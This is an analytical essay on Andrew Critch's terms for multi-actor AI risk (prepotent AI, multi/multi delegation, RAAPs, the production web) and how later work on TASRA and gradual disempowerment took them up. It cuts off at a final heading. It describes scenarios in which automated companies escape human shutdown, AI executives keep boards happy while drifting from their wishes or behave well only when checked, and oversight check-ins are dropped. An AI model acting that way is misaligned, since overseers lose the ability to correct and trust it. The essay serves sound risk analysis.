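# Andrew Critch's terms for AI risk with many actors, and their influence

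## Prepotent AI and delegation from many people to many systems

Andrew Critch is a mathematician and AI safety researcher who argues that the interaction of many AI systems and institutions could destroy humanity, even if no single system or person is the cause. Between 2020 and 2023 he introduced a set of terms for this danger. The earliest, "prepotent AI" and "multi/multi delegation", come from a long report he wrote with the machine learning researcher David Krueger.

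Critch finished a doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2013 and then worked as an algorithmic stock trader. From 2015 to 2017 he was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the long-term risks of AI. He then joined the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where he is still a research scientist. His main work is now in industry. MATS's *Andrew Critch*, a profile from a training program for AI safety researchers, lists him as chief executive of Encultured AI, which does business as HealthcareAgents. He also co-founded theMultiplicity.ai, which puts one question to models from several companies and compares the answers, according to *theMultiplicity.ai*, a listing on the software marketplace G2. Critch was posting essays about AI safety on the forum LessWrong as recently as March 2026.

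Critch's work draws on three ideas from the wider field. Alignment is how far an AI system acts as the person or group it serves would want. Critch treats it as a matter of degree, which leaves open how much misalignment humanity could tolerate. His 2020 report uses "existential risk" narrowly to mean a risk of human extinction, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom also counts futures in which humanity survives but stagnates permanently. Finally, people who write about AI risk distinguish unipolar scenarios, in which one AI-enabled power dominates, from multipolar scenarios, in which several compete or trade.

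Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, examine twenty-nine technical research directions and ask how each might help or harm humanity's chances of survival. They focus on human activity because natural extinction is unlikely. Humanity has gone a hundred centuries without a natural extinction, so Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of an event unseen in *n* trials at 1/(*n* + 2), gives about a 1% chance of one in the next century. They otherwise avoid forecasts, and they say their main aim is not to show that AI is likely to cause human extinction.

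### What makes a system prepotent

Critch and Krueger call an AI system prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as significantly as everything humanity has done to the planet so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and if no group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the change. The second condition holds only if the group would fail even if all its members suddenly agreed to act. Diverting the change into another form does not count as stopping it.

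The unanimity test excludes every case in which people fail to stop a harmful process because they disagree or because each waits for the others to act first. Critch and Krueger compare uncoordinated AI development to carbon emissions, which countries keep producing for local economic reasons despite the shared danger. A unanimous humanity could end those emissions. By the same standard, an AI-driven change that people could halt but never agree to halt is not prepotent, however deadly it is. ARCHES mentions a related case, in which humanity could prevent its own extinction at every point and never does, but leaves it outside the main discussion, which is a large omission for a work so concerned with coordination.

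The second condition also distinguishes prepotent AI from transformative AI, the funder Open Philanthropy's earlier term for systems with an impact on roughly the scale of the first condition. Humans might be able to undo the changes a transformative system makes, but once a prepotent system is operating, they can at most steer the change. This is true whether the system had its power at launch or acquired it later.

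Prepotence also differs from superintelligence, which Bostrom defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. Critch and Krueger object that a system could threaten humanity without most of those abilities, and that Bostrom's argument for expecting a superintelligence to be unstoppable relies on it behaving roughly like a rational agent. Prepotence requires neither broad intellect nor agency. They define an "AI system" as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, so many simple programs together could qualify.

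ARCHES names several capabilities that might be enough to make an AI system prepotent. One is technological autonomy, the ability to outdo the world's best scientists and engineers combined at original research. Such a system could build prepotent successors, or expand its own industry until humans were as helpless against it as other animals are against human industry. Another is replication speed. A virus can kill an organism vastly more complex than itself because it needs to defeat only the immune system, and self-copying machines that consumed resources faster than civilization could respond would not need general intelligence either. The last is social acumen, the skill to talk nations into ceding control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. ARCHES cites the Holocaust as a human precedent, tracing it in large part to the words of one man during a time of unrest.

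These arguments are that prepotence is possible in principle, but they don't all fit Critch's description of it. On the web page where he presents the report, he calls prepotence a weaker property than human-level AI or superintelligence. The replicator fits that description well, but technological autonomy fits it poorly, since outperforming the world's scientists collectively is harder than matching one human. Human-level ability also doesn't guarantee prepotence. A single machine as clever as a person would not be prepotent if the staff in its building could cut the power.

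### From prepotence to extinction

Since alignment comes in degrees, Critch and Krueger had to choose a point at which to call a prepotent system misaligned. They chose human survival, defining misaligned prepotent AI as AI whose deployment would create conditions in which the human species cannot survive. This makes the category easy to agree on, but oddly, a prepotent system that kept humanity alive in permanent misery would not count as misaligned.

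Critch and Krueger use the Human Fragility Argument to explain why they expect a prepotent system to be deadly. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, complex food, and a narrow range of temperature, pressure and radiation, while machines already work on the sea floor and on Mars. A prepotent system, by definition, changes the Earth on a global scale and nobody can stop it. Changes that look harmless at first may, if they compound, breach one of the conditions for human life. Any particular route to an uninhabitable planet is improbable, but there are many routes, so the chance that at least one comes about is much higher. Critch and Krueger conclude that most possible future states of the Earth are unsurvivable, and that a prepotent system deployed without any effort to make it safe would probably bring about one of them.

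The weak point is the move from "most possible states" to "probably". Even if survivable states make up a tiny share of all possible states, a deployed system is unlikely to produce one only if the process that creates the system picks among states more or less evenly, and builders do not pick that way. Most possible mixtures of chemicals would poison a patient, but we can infer very little from this about the tablets a pharmacist hands over. The premise about accumulation is also incomplete, because many small chances add up to a large one only if the routes are fairly independent, and a single safeguard that kept the atmosphere stable would block many of them together. Finally, the first condition of prepotence requires a change as large as the one humanity has already made and survived.

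Critch and Krueger apply the strong conclusion only to an "arbitrarily generated" prepotent system, which they compare to an arbitrarily generated planet. They say the real question is what distribution the system comes from, and that depends on how much coordinated effort goes into safety. They do not try to say how much would be enough. The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents suggests that tightly coupled, complex systems fail sooner or later, while research on highly reliable organizations describes hazardous operations that have run for decades without incident. Critch and Krueger also ask why anyone should risk building prepotent AI when highly beneficial AI need not be prepotent.

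The argument therefore can't be used to estimate a probability for any system that people have designed with care. It is still a reason to think good intentions might not be enough. A team that fails to notice that its system is prepotent will have planned precautions for a weaker one, so its design effort offers less protection than it seems to. The comparison with a random draw is much more reasonable when no one designed the prepotent system as a whole, as can happen when many parties each build a part.

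### Many people, many systems

ARCHES describes the relation between humans and AI as delegation, in which people hand tasks they want done to machines. The term leaves responsibility with the people and doesn't assume that an AI system has a point of view. Critch and Krueger classify delegation by the number of human stakeholders and the number of AI systems, in that order. In single/single delegation, one stakeholder relies on one system. The stakeholder may be an institution if it is united enough for the system to treat it as one person. In single/multi delegation, one stakeholder uses several systems, as a user of theMultiplicity.ai does. In multi/single delegation, several stakeholders share one system. In multi/multi delegation, several stakeholders use several systems, as in a stock market full of competing trading programs.

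Critch and Krueger observe that most technical work on catastrophic risk had concerned the single/single case, which they find understandable because getting a machine to do what even one person wants is hard. They doubt, however, that the world would stay single/single for long after someone solved that problem. Outsiders would want some control over such a powerful system, and its creators might disagree about how to use it, especially if they had never expected to succeed and so had never settled the matter. Either development would increase the number of stakeholders. The number of systems would grow too, because the creators could sell copies for profit and rival groups, having seen what the system can do, would have reason to reproduce it. Critch and Krueger summarize this as the multiplicity thesis, which holds that soon after effective single/single delegation arrives, there will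 likely be incentives to increase the number of stakeholders, systems, or both.

This claim is only about incentives, not outcomes. All four pathways also take time, so the result could still be unipolar if the first such system became prepotent before anyone copied it or before outsiders gained a say.

Critch and Krueger present an optimistic and a pessimistic view of how people would cope with delegating to many AI systems. In the optimistic view, institutions would manage by ordinary, non-technical means. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol against ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, only fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage, and a community with no formal hierarchy has governed the internet's basic protocols by "rough consensus and running code". The pessimistic view draws on the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms interacted to cause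 one of the most dramatic events in the history of financial markets. Critch and Krueger also cite the First World War, whose commanders had not adapted to the machine gun, and a thought experiment in which half of humanity suddenly thinks a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might advance rapidly, but pollution and attempts to seize power might also increase rapidly.

The historical cases differ most in speed. A fourteen-year response is quick for a treaty but would be useless against a process that takes an afternoon, so much depends on how quickly problems from multi/multi delegation would develop. Critch and Krueger don't predict this. They make what they describe as a value judgement, that it is wise to work out the technical problems of multi/multi delegation before the world becomes unstable enough to need the solutions. One can accept this without believing that disaster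 is likely. Critch himself leaned toward worry. In an interview on the AI Alignment Podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risk, he said the most likely source of existential risk was the side effects of competition among many AI systems and their stakeholders, in areas where industry has no natural incentive to deal with safety.

### A machine economy as a test case

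ARCHES brings these ideas together in a scenario that Critch and Krueger label risk type 2b, the economic displacement of humans. Idealistic founders set up autonomous corporations to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more efficient or transparent. Others set up similar companies in mining, oil drilling and forestry, which supply the first group with raw materials. Eventually a combination of these companies can sustain and expand an economy without human participation. Humans then have nothing to trade that the companies need, and most people lose the power to bid for the survival of their own species. Critch later developed this scenario into what he called the production web.

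Such an economy could be prepotent even if no single company in it is, because the definition allows the whole network to count as one system. People could shut down one mining firm, and the world would look much the same afterwards. But a fully mechanized economy that kept growing could plausibly match the impact of the industrial revolution, which would meet the first condition. The second condition, that even a unanimous humanity could not stop it, is harder to meet. Critch and Krueger argue from the loss of trade leverage, but besides striking or boycotting, people could cut power lines or send in armies. The machine economy meets the second condition only if it can withstand force as well, for instance because it also runs the power grid and makes the weapons, or because humans have lost the skills to operate anything without it.

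ARCHES treats human enfeeblement as a separate risk, type 2c. People who leave physical and mental work to machines may grow weaker at both, and may then mismanage the dangerous technologies they have inherited. The paper proposes tracking measures such as literacy, numeracy, attention span and working memory to detect any decline. It acknowledges that most existing research on technology and health is observational, which makes causes hard to establish. Still, enfeeblement offers a reason why people might be unable to stop the machine economy even if they all wanted to, which the displacement scenario does not.

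If the economy became prepotent, the Human Fragility Argument would apply to it with more force than to a laboratory's product. Each company's owners chose its purpose, but nobody chose the purpose of the whole economy, and nobody in particular is responsible for keeping its total consumption and waste compatible with human life. The leading companies would have to coordinate to provide, or at least permit, something like welfare and environmental protection for people who contribute nothing to their output. Critch and Krueger therefore call for mechanisms that keep humans and human-aligned AI systems economically relevant. Later research on gradual disempowerment addressed the same concern.

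### The fate of the word

*The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), a post on a personal blog, recommended "prepotent" over "generally intelligent" and "superintelligent" as a more useful concept for analyzing existential risk. *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential* restated the term's definition on LessWrong for readers who had not read the report.

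The term "prepotent AI" was not widely adopted. Matthijs Maas's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. It groups "prepotent AI" with other terms for extremely hazardous capabilities, such as "rogue AI" and "runaway AI", while Maas credits "strong AI", "superintelligence" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) with the longest track record and the greatest visibility. A policy guide, *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, concentrates on six terms, including "frontier AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence" but not "prepotent AI". Even Critch seems to have made little use of the word "prepotent" in presenting his later work, as it does not appear in the title of any LessWrong post he published between the end of 2022 and March 2026.

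Unfamiliarity may explain part of this, but the definition also has a practical drawback. Maas warns that when a term depends on a technology's impact on society, people may be able to apply it with confidence only in retrospect. He is discussing terms such as "transformative AI", but the warning applies at least as well to prepotence, because by the time anyone could confirm that a system met both conditions, it would be too late to stop it. Critch and Krueger asked for a rigorous theory that would let developers recognize prepotence in advance, and without one a regulator could not easily write the term into a rule.

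## Robust agent-agnostic processes and the production web

The displacement scenario in ARCHES does not explain why a machine economy would keep growing if the people who own its companies began to have doubts. Critch offered an explanation in a 2021 LessWrong post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A RAAP is a process among many agents that tends to continue no matter which agents carry out its steps.

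Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead and choose the route without changing where the group ends up. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going. Critch thinks that, similarly, aligning or shutting down one AI system or one company may not stop a dangerous process, and may even be harder than changing the conditions under which all companies operate.

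A robust process probably contains a control loop, meaning feedback that returns it to its course after a disturbance. In a market, the feedback is competition. If one firm slows down to keep people in charge, faster firms take its customers, and the slower firm either speeds up or shrinks. Either way, the market soon moves as fast as before, though nobody planned this. Critch advises against treating the process itself as an agent and wonders whether "resilient" would be a better word than "robust". He also notes that some RAAPs are good, such as the routines that keep highly reliable organizations safe.

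### How the production web grows

The production web is Critch's scenario of automated companies that trade with one another until they need no humans and no human can stop them. It begins with a new algorithm that combines language processing and planning. Rival software firms use it to build assistants that study a company's cash flow, workflows and staff relations and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the assistants can manage staff directly. Companies that don't use them fall behind their competitors, so the assistants spread through nearly every industry and even replace some chief executives.

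The most automated companies close deals fastest, and they increasingly trade with each other. Firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities join robotic manufacturers that can build almost anything, and eventually the network needs nothing from outside companies. One company in the network develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced their workers with software and robots, and the workers have left with generous payoffs.

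People have little reason to object at this stage, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Even the boards can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. The courts don't help, because they judge antitrust cases by consumer welfare and consumers are doing well. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, and humanity dies out.

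That is version 1a, in which companies automate management first. In version 1b, coding assistants replace engineers first, and a later tool takes over management. In version 1c, some banks automate and keep the companies' business, while governments demand detailed reports on spending. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow or lose importance. Some citizens ask for a shutdown, but governments see no way to do this without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

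The ending stays the same because competition rewards whoever automates the next task, in whatever order. But Critch wrote all three endings, so their agreement illustrates his definition and is not evidence for it. All three versions assume that competition stays fierce and regulators fall behind, and a harder test would change those assumptions as well as who does what and when. In the real economy, large, inefficient firms can survive for decades, and a rich country might keep strict rules without losing its importance. Critch's remedy depends on something like this being possible, since he proposes reducing competitive pressure to a "tolerable level" and getting companies to deal with each other more cooperatively. He admits that nobody has worked out what level is tolerable.

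Critch's "flash war" story applies the same reasoning to war. Two countries build AI systems to watch each other's weapons and set them to retaliate with total destruction. One system malfunctions and triggers the retaliation, which kills everyone. In a second version, human officers make the decision, but they have public orders to retaliate if the system reports an attack, so the result is the same. Better detectors would make this less likely, but the underlying process is deterring threats with threats. Critch also tells a fast version of the production web, in which trading software covers the Earth with factories little more than a year after its release.

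### Earlier versions of the idea

Critch credits several predecessors, including the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Alexander imagined a battery company that replaces its inventor, workers, chief executive and finally its owners with algorithms, until it makes batteries only for trucks that supply other automated companies. In his simplest case, one firm turns steel into mining robots, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and together they could expand forever without a human customer. Alexander was less worried than Critch. He thought such a loop would form only by accident, because people finance companies to get something for themselves, and he expected superintelligence to arrive before a whole economy of this kind could develop. Critch also cites Alexander's earlier essay "Meditations on Moloch", in which Alexander asks who keeps a system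 going if everyone hates it and answers "Moloch", a name for the situation rather than for any person in it.

The closest academic concept is "structural risk". Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that the usual division into accidents and misuse draws attention to the last person or machine in a chain of causes. In many situations, they wrote, changing one agent's behavior would leave the risk about the same. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. Their real example was an Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018, though it had detected the person early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the emergency brake off because they feared a sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when they felt pressure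 to impress a new chief executive.

Critch thinks Zwetsloot and Dafoe pay too little attention to the control loops that keep such pressures in place. The difference is small, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats robust agent-agnostic processes and structural risk as essentially the same idea. The Uber case supports both concepts because it shows competition weakening a safety measure inside one company. However, an investigation afterwards found the cause, while people in the production web fail to find it in time.

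### Would loyal machines let this happen?

Critch's post led to a long argument in the comments, mainly with the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy. Kosoy thought the stories described ordinary misalignment, since the management assistants were not pursuing their owners' goals. Christiano agreed, arguing that an aligned firm would also automate fully, join the network and produce as efficiently as it could. He said competition explains why firms produce and invest so much, but not why the proceeds stop going to shareholders. He also asked why aligned systems wouldn't work as hard to secure oxygen, if it ran short, as they do to build factories.

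Critch replied that the cause was a bargaining failure, in which the parties fail to reach an available agreement that they would all prefer to the outcome they get. He conceded that he should have said so more clearly in the post. As he pictures it, an automated chief executive at first meets its board regularly so the board can correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but nobody arranges a deal, and antitrust law may make one harder to reach.

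A small game with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Two companies share a market worth 100. If they work at the same speed, each earns 50. If only one drops its check-ins, it becomes faster and earns 80, while the other earns 20. A board that drops the check-ins also loses 20, the value it puts on the decisions it would have corrected.

| | B keeps check-ins | B drops check-ins |
|---|---|---|
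| **A keeps check-ins** | A 50, B 50 | A 20, B 60 |
| **A drops check-ins** | A 60, B 20 | A 30, B 30 |

A does better by dropping its check-ins whether B keeps its own (60 instead of 50) or drops them (30 instead of 20). The same is true for B, so both boards drop their check-ins. Each ends up with 30 instead of the 50 it would have had if both had kept them, even though both chief executives have been loyal throughout.

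With these numbers, a board gains by dropping the check-ins only if it values the control it gives up at less than 30. A board that expected to lose its company or its members' lives would keep the check-ins whatever its rival did. The game can therefore explain why sensible boards accept a moderate loss of control. It can explain extinction only if the boards also underestimate the danger, or if each bears only a small part of a harm that falls on everyone.

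Christiano disputed that the chief executive in Critch's account was aligned. He considers both keeping a board happy while drifting further from what it really wants and behaving well only when someone can check to be central examples of misalignment. He is right about the later stages of the story. Critch's post describes the companies' true objectives as opaque parameters that developers had tuned for productive business practices, and in the comments Critch agreed to call such firms "misaligned", though he would have preferred "imperfectly aligned". Competition still helps to explain why people would deploy such systems and then stop checking them. The story depends on both misalignment and competitive pressure, and fixing either would make it much less plausible.

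Kosoy also argued that loyal AI systems could design the cooperation themselves. In the game, the two chief executives could each propose to keep the check-ins for as long as the other company did. She added that even an uncooperative system would have reason to make itself cooperative if it saw a small chance that its rivals would do the same. She thought it plausible that solving alignment for single systems would largely solve cooperation too, though she wanted more research. Critch answered that being aligned does not automatically make a system successful at bargaining. Kosoy's solution works if systems learn to negotiate and verify agreements before boards hand over control, but software might be able to run a company long before it can arrange a deal among thousands of rivals.

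The researcher Carl Shulman made a similar case about governments. A few great powers control much of the world's economy and even more of its AI industry, and they already regulate companies over much smaller dangers. If their leaders had honest AI advisers, the advisers would warn them that they were about to die, and the leaders would have strong reason to force a slowdown. Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10% chance that humans would go extinct this century because two or more cultures raced to give up control of their technology, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power. Shulman's argument is strong for a danger that advisers can foresee, but weaker for a slow loss of control in which each step looks profitable and no forecast is alarming enough to act on.

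### How fast small differences add up

Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree partly because small shortfalls may compound. He pointed out that 1 to the power of a million is 1, while 0.9999 to the power of a million is nowhere near 1 (it is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴). The second figure is the chance of completing a million steps without an error if each step independently has a one in ten thousand chance of going wrong. Alexander had a similar worry about a hundred layers of companies, each serving the one before it slightly badly. If each layer were 99% faithful, the hundred layers together would be about 37% faithful.

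Critch's calculation assumes that nobody corrects errors. The expected number of errors in a million steps is only a hundred, and most of them might be trivial. If a review found and repaired every fault after each thousand steps, the system would contain an unrepaired error only about 5% of the time, however long it ran. Errors are also unlikely to be independent, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. This makes a flawless run more likely, but a serious fault could also appear everywhere at once. Critch's figure is a poor estimate of what happens to nearly aligned systems that people keep correcting. It fits his story better, because the boards in it have cancelled the reviews.

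Compounding also affects the cost of keeping humans alive. Critch argued that entities that aim only to acquire more resources tend to defeat those that also value things like good relationships between parents and children. Christiano replied that the first kind would win very slowly. He estimated that if the average owner saves 99% and another saves 95%, the second owner's share of the world will fall by about half while the economy grows ten-thousandfold. In the simplest model, where wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction saved, that share would fall by only about a third. In that model, an owner who saved only half would still become a hundred times richer, though their share of the world would shrink to about 1% of its original size.

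A shrinking share is harmless as long as property rights hold, but it could be fatal if richer neighbors can take what they want. Christiano named war and insecure property as the most obvious ways this kind of competition could do harm, and he thought it important to discuss treaties that might prevent them.

Critch agreed that supporting humans would cost little in the long run, but he worried about the early period. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a subculture that puts efficiency first builds fully automated companies. Each gain is too small to alarm anyone, but the gains add up until the other culture copies the approach to keep pace. Christiano asked why the subculture would gain influence faster than people who also invest but care about human flourishing. Critch answered that the production-minded parts of rival cultures might cooperate with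 each other better than the cultures as a whole do. He drew on a suggestion by Wei Dai, a writer on LessWrong, that groups with uniform values coordinate more easily.

Christiano asked for a concrete case. He said American widget makers would not give their insights to Chinese ones, because firms that gave insights away would lose to firms that sold them. Critch suggested that automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less where both gained. This shows that such firms could make deals, but not that they would agree more easily on widgets than on human safety. His better argument is that bargains over production succeed first because production is a simple objective and human values are complex. But a minimum level of oxygen is about as easy to write into a contract as a price. The claim that firms that aim only for growth win early remained the least developed part of his case.

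### Where an extra researcher helps most

Critch argued that companies will work on single-system alignment anyway, because they have strong commercial reasons to make their systems do what they want. He concluded that an additional researcher who cares about human extinction would do more good by working on bargaining, cooperation and governance. He did not want Christiano or other alignment researchers to switch, and he said he would change his mind if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to control their systems. Later in the exchange, he thought it might be better simply to encourage people to work on both problems.

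Christiano observed that in Critch's story the companies do try, and fail. Few people were working on alignment in 2021, so each one made a large proportional difference, and a field is hard to expand quickly. AI might also progress too fast for companies to solve the problem just in time. Finally, customers might be content with systems that only appear to do a good job. Critch's view of deployment supports this last point, since he expected companies to release a system once it was reliable enough to give its owners a competitive advantage, a lower standard than human survival requires. If so, companies can't be relied on to finish the work.

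Evidence from 2026 supports Critch's premise but not his conclusion. Companies do work on alignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) devotes more than sixty pages to misalignment in high-stakes settings and argues that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in the models it covers. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that case for METR, which evaluates AI models. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light and covered one company, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea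 that industry has alignment under control.

Faster AI progress makes Christiano's worry about timing more serious. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. If the risk is low mainly because capabilities are limited, faster progress leaves less time to find a better basis for safety.

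Bargaining between companies is doing no better. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that companies could verify each other's commitments on the pace of development. Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that the evaluator METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. In the game, this is like one board promising to keep its check-ins while its rivals remain free to drop theirs. This supports Critch's view that bargaining needs more work. But Gyges's objections concern independence, staffing and legal power, so the extra person might do more good as an auditor or a lawyer than as a computer scientist.

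## How later research took up these ideas

Later work can resemble Critch's because its authors read him, worked with him, or reached the same conclusion from other sources. Later uses of the production web begin with Critch himself, who retold the story in a paper with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell.

### The production web in a taxonomy of risks

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) classify the ways AI could harm a whole society according to who is accountable. They ask whether a unified group created the technology, whether its creators expected a large impact, and whether they expected or intended harm. The answers lead to six types of risk, from harm for which no single creator is responsible to deliberate use by states. The method comes from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers divide all possible failures into branches so that they overlook none. Critch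 and Russell concede that a complete scheme can still be useless, such as one that sorts risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number.

The production web illustrates the first type, in which nobody in particular is to blame. It follows a smaller story about a program that predicts who will be arrested. Employers use the program to screen applicants, so people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some turn to theft. The police use the same program to choose suspects, and each arrest makes the next prediction worse. This story requires little more than better prediction software, so it makes the production web easier to believe.

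The 2021 versions of the production web all end with humanity dying out, but in the 2023 version people still have to decide when and how to shut the companies down. At best, they succeed but suffer decades of economic disruption, possibly with famine. At worst, they fight the companies, or die before they can organize a defense. The 2023 ending makes a weaker claim that is easier to defend. It also means the machine economy might not be prepotent in the strict sense, since a united humanity could still stop it, though it would suffer terribly.

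Critch and Russell illustrate the harm of dependence with ants that feed on acacia trees. The ants eventually lose the ability to digest anything else and must then protect the trees to survive. The comparison supports the claim that dependence can make a harmful partner hard to abandon. It is less useful as an argument about extinction, because the trees keep their ants alive.

Audits of individual companies would miss a danger that arises from interactions between them. Critch and Russell therefore want an institution to monitor the worldwide "algorithmic economy" and assess whether humanity can still shut it down or redirect it. They also want governments to regulate algorithms much as they regulate food and drugs.

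TASRA keeps the terms single/single and multi/multi delegation but does not use "prepotent" or "robust agent-agnostic process", and it cites neither ARCHES nor the 2021 post. People who cite TASRA for the production web may therefore never have seen the earlier versions. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell modeled humanity and its machines as one human and one machine, but he and Critch now call that model insufficient.

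*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database compiled from existing classifications of AI risk, includes TASRA among its sources. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that TASRA does not address whether humans help to cause a catastrophe, or how many do. Both discuss TASRA as a classification, so neither is evidence that the production web persuaded anyone.

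### Extinction by industrial dehumanization

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch estimated that humanity had about a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI. He assigned 35% to extinction after people lose control of one of the first AGI systems, and another 50% to "extinction by industrial dehumanization", in which automated industries gradually become able to sustain an economy without people. He placed four fifths of that 50% between 2030 and 2040, and expected the last humans to die between 2040 and 2050.

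The 50% falls entirely within the 65% of futures that escape the first danger. Critch therefore believed that even if AGI arrived safely, humanity would have about a 77% chance (50/65) of dying this way. In 2021 he had estimated "at least" a 10% chance of extinction from a race between cultures. These are personal judgments, and the post contains no model that another forecaster could use to derive them.

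The 2024 post also names a new cause, an attitude Critch calls "successionism" because it treats machines as humanity's successors. In the 2021 story, competition forces reluctant boards to give up control, but by 2024 Critch expected 1–10% of people to accept the change willingly. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he guessed that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, would accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. This helps him answer Christiano's objection that aligned systems would protect their owners, since a perfectly obedient system could help an owner who doesn't mind if humanity ends.

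It is harder to see how such a small group would prevail. If it started with 5% of the world's wealth, its wealth would have to grow about 34% a year relative to everyone else's for it to own half after ten years. Critch says the process would empower this minority as it went along, but he doesn't explain why their companies would grow so much faster than those of people who want to live. Competition might push other owners to copy them, as in the production web, but then successionism only starts the process and the older argument has to explain most of the outcome.

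Critch's remedy is to strengthen industries that serve humans rather than machines, such as healthcare, agriculture and education. Their owners would have a commercial interest in keeping people alive, and he hopes they would lobby for human survival as effectively as other industries lobby for themselves. This is why he moved into health technology. When a reader asked how people could maintain such influence without economic, political or military power, Critch replied that they couldn't, and that humans must keep some economic or political power to avoid extinction. His plan could therefore preserve the influence people still have but not restore what they have lost, since a hospital, for example, has a reason to care for patients only while they, or someone acting for them, can pay.

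### Institutions that need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this point to society as a whole. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. People steer institutions deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions run on human labor and thought. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

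The economy is the simplest case. Workers have received around 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Companies pay people to work, and people spend the money on what they want. If AI does the work instead, companies can keep producing and trading while most people lose the income that gave companies a reason to make what they want.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", whose governments live on income such as oil revenue and so can listen less to their citizens. An AI-powered state could collect most of its revenue from automated companies, and its security forces would no longer include people who might refuse an order. The oil comparison is suggestive, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so existing institutions may matter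 as much as the source of revenue.

The paper's argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas that badly damage the communities holding them have tended to disappear with those communities. If AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful idea can survive without healthy human followers. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behavior in models from other companies. The harm was small, as the paper acknowledges, and people did much of the spreading.

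These systems can also weaken each other. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This prevents poverty, but citizens now depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on their taxes. In Critch's production web story, governments mostly fail to keep up with the companies, whereas here they have their own reasons to need people less. This helps explain why people couldn't stop a prepotent economy by force, which was a problem for that idea. If police and armies are automated too, people have fewer means of resisting.

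Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to obtain food or energy. They say disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction but give no probability or date. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Their suggestions include measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, taxing AI revenue and limiting what AI systems may own.

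David Krueger, who wrote ARCHES with Critch, is one of the paper's six authors. The paper cites ARCHES, TASRA and the 2024 forecast, and it introduces TASRA's summary of the production web with the words "One of these matches ours". It does not cite the 2021 post or use the term "robust agent-agnostic process". However, its claim that people and institutions following local incentives could be enough to cause the disaster closely resembles that idea.

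But Critch was one source among several. The authors also credit Alexander's essay on an ascended economy and a 2019 essay in which Christiano described a slow catastrophe caused by machines that pursue whatever people can measure. They quote Bostrom's 2002 warning that evolutionary development might erode humanity's core values. All three predate ARCHES. The argument about states draws on the historian Charles Tilly, who traced responsive government to rulers' need for taxes and soldiers. Critch's clearest contribution was the closed loop of companies that no longer need human workers or customers.

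### Cooperative AI

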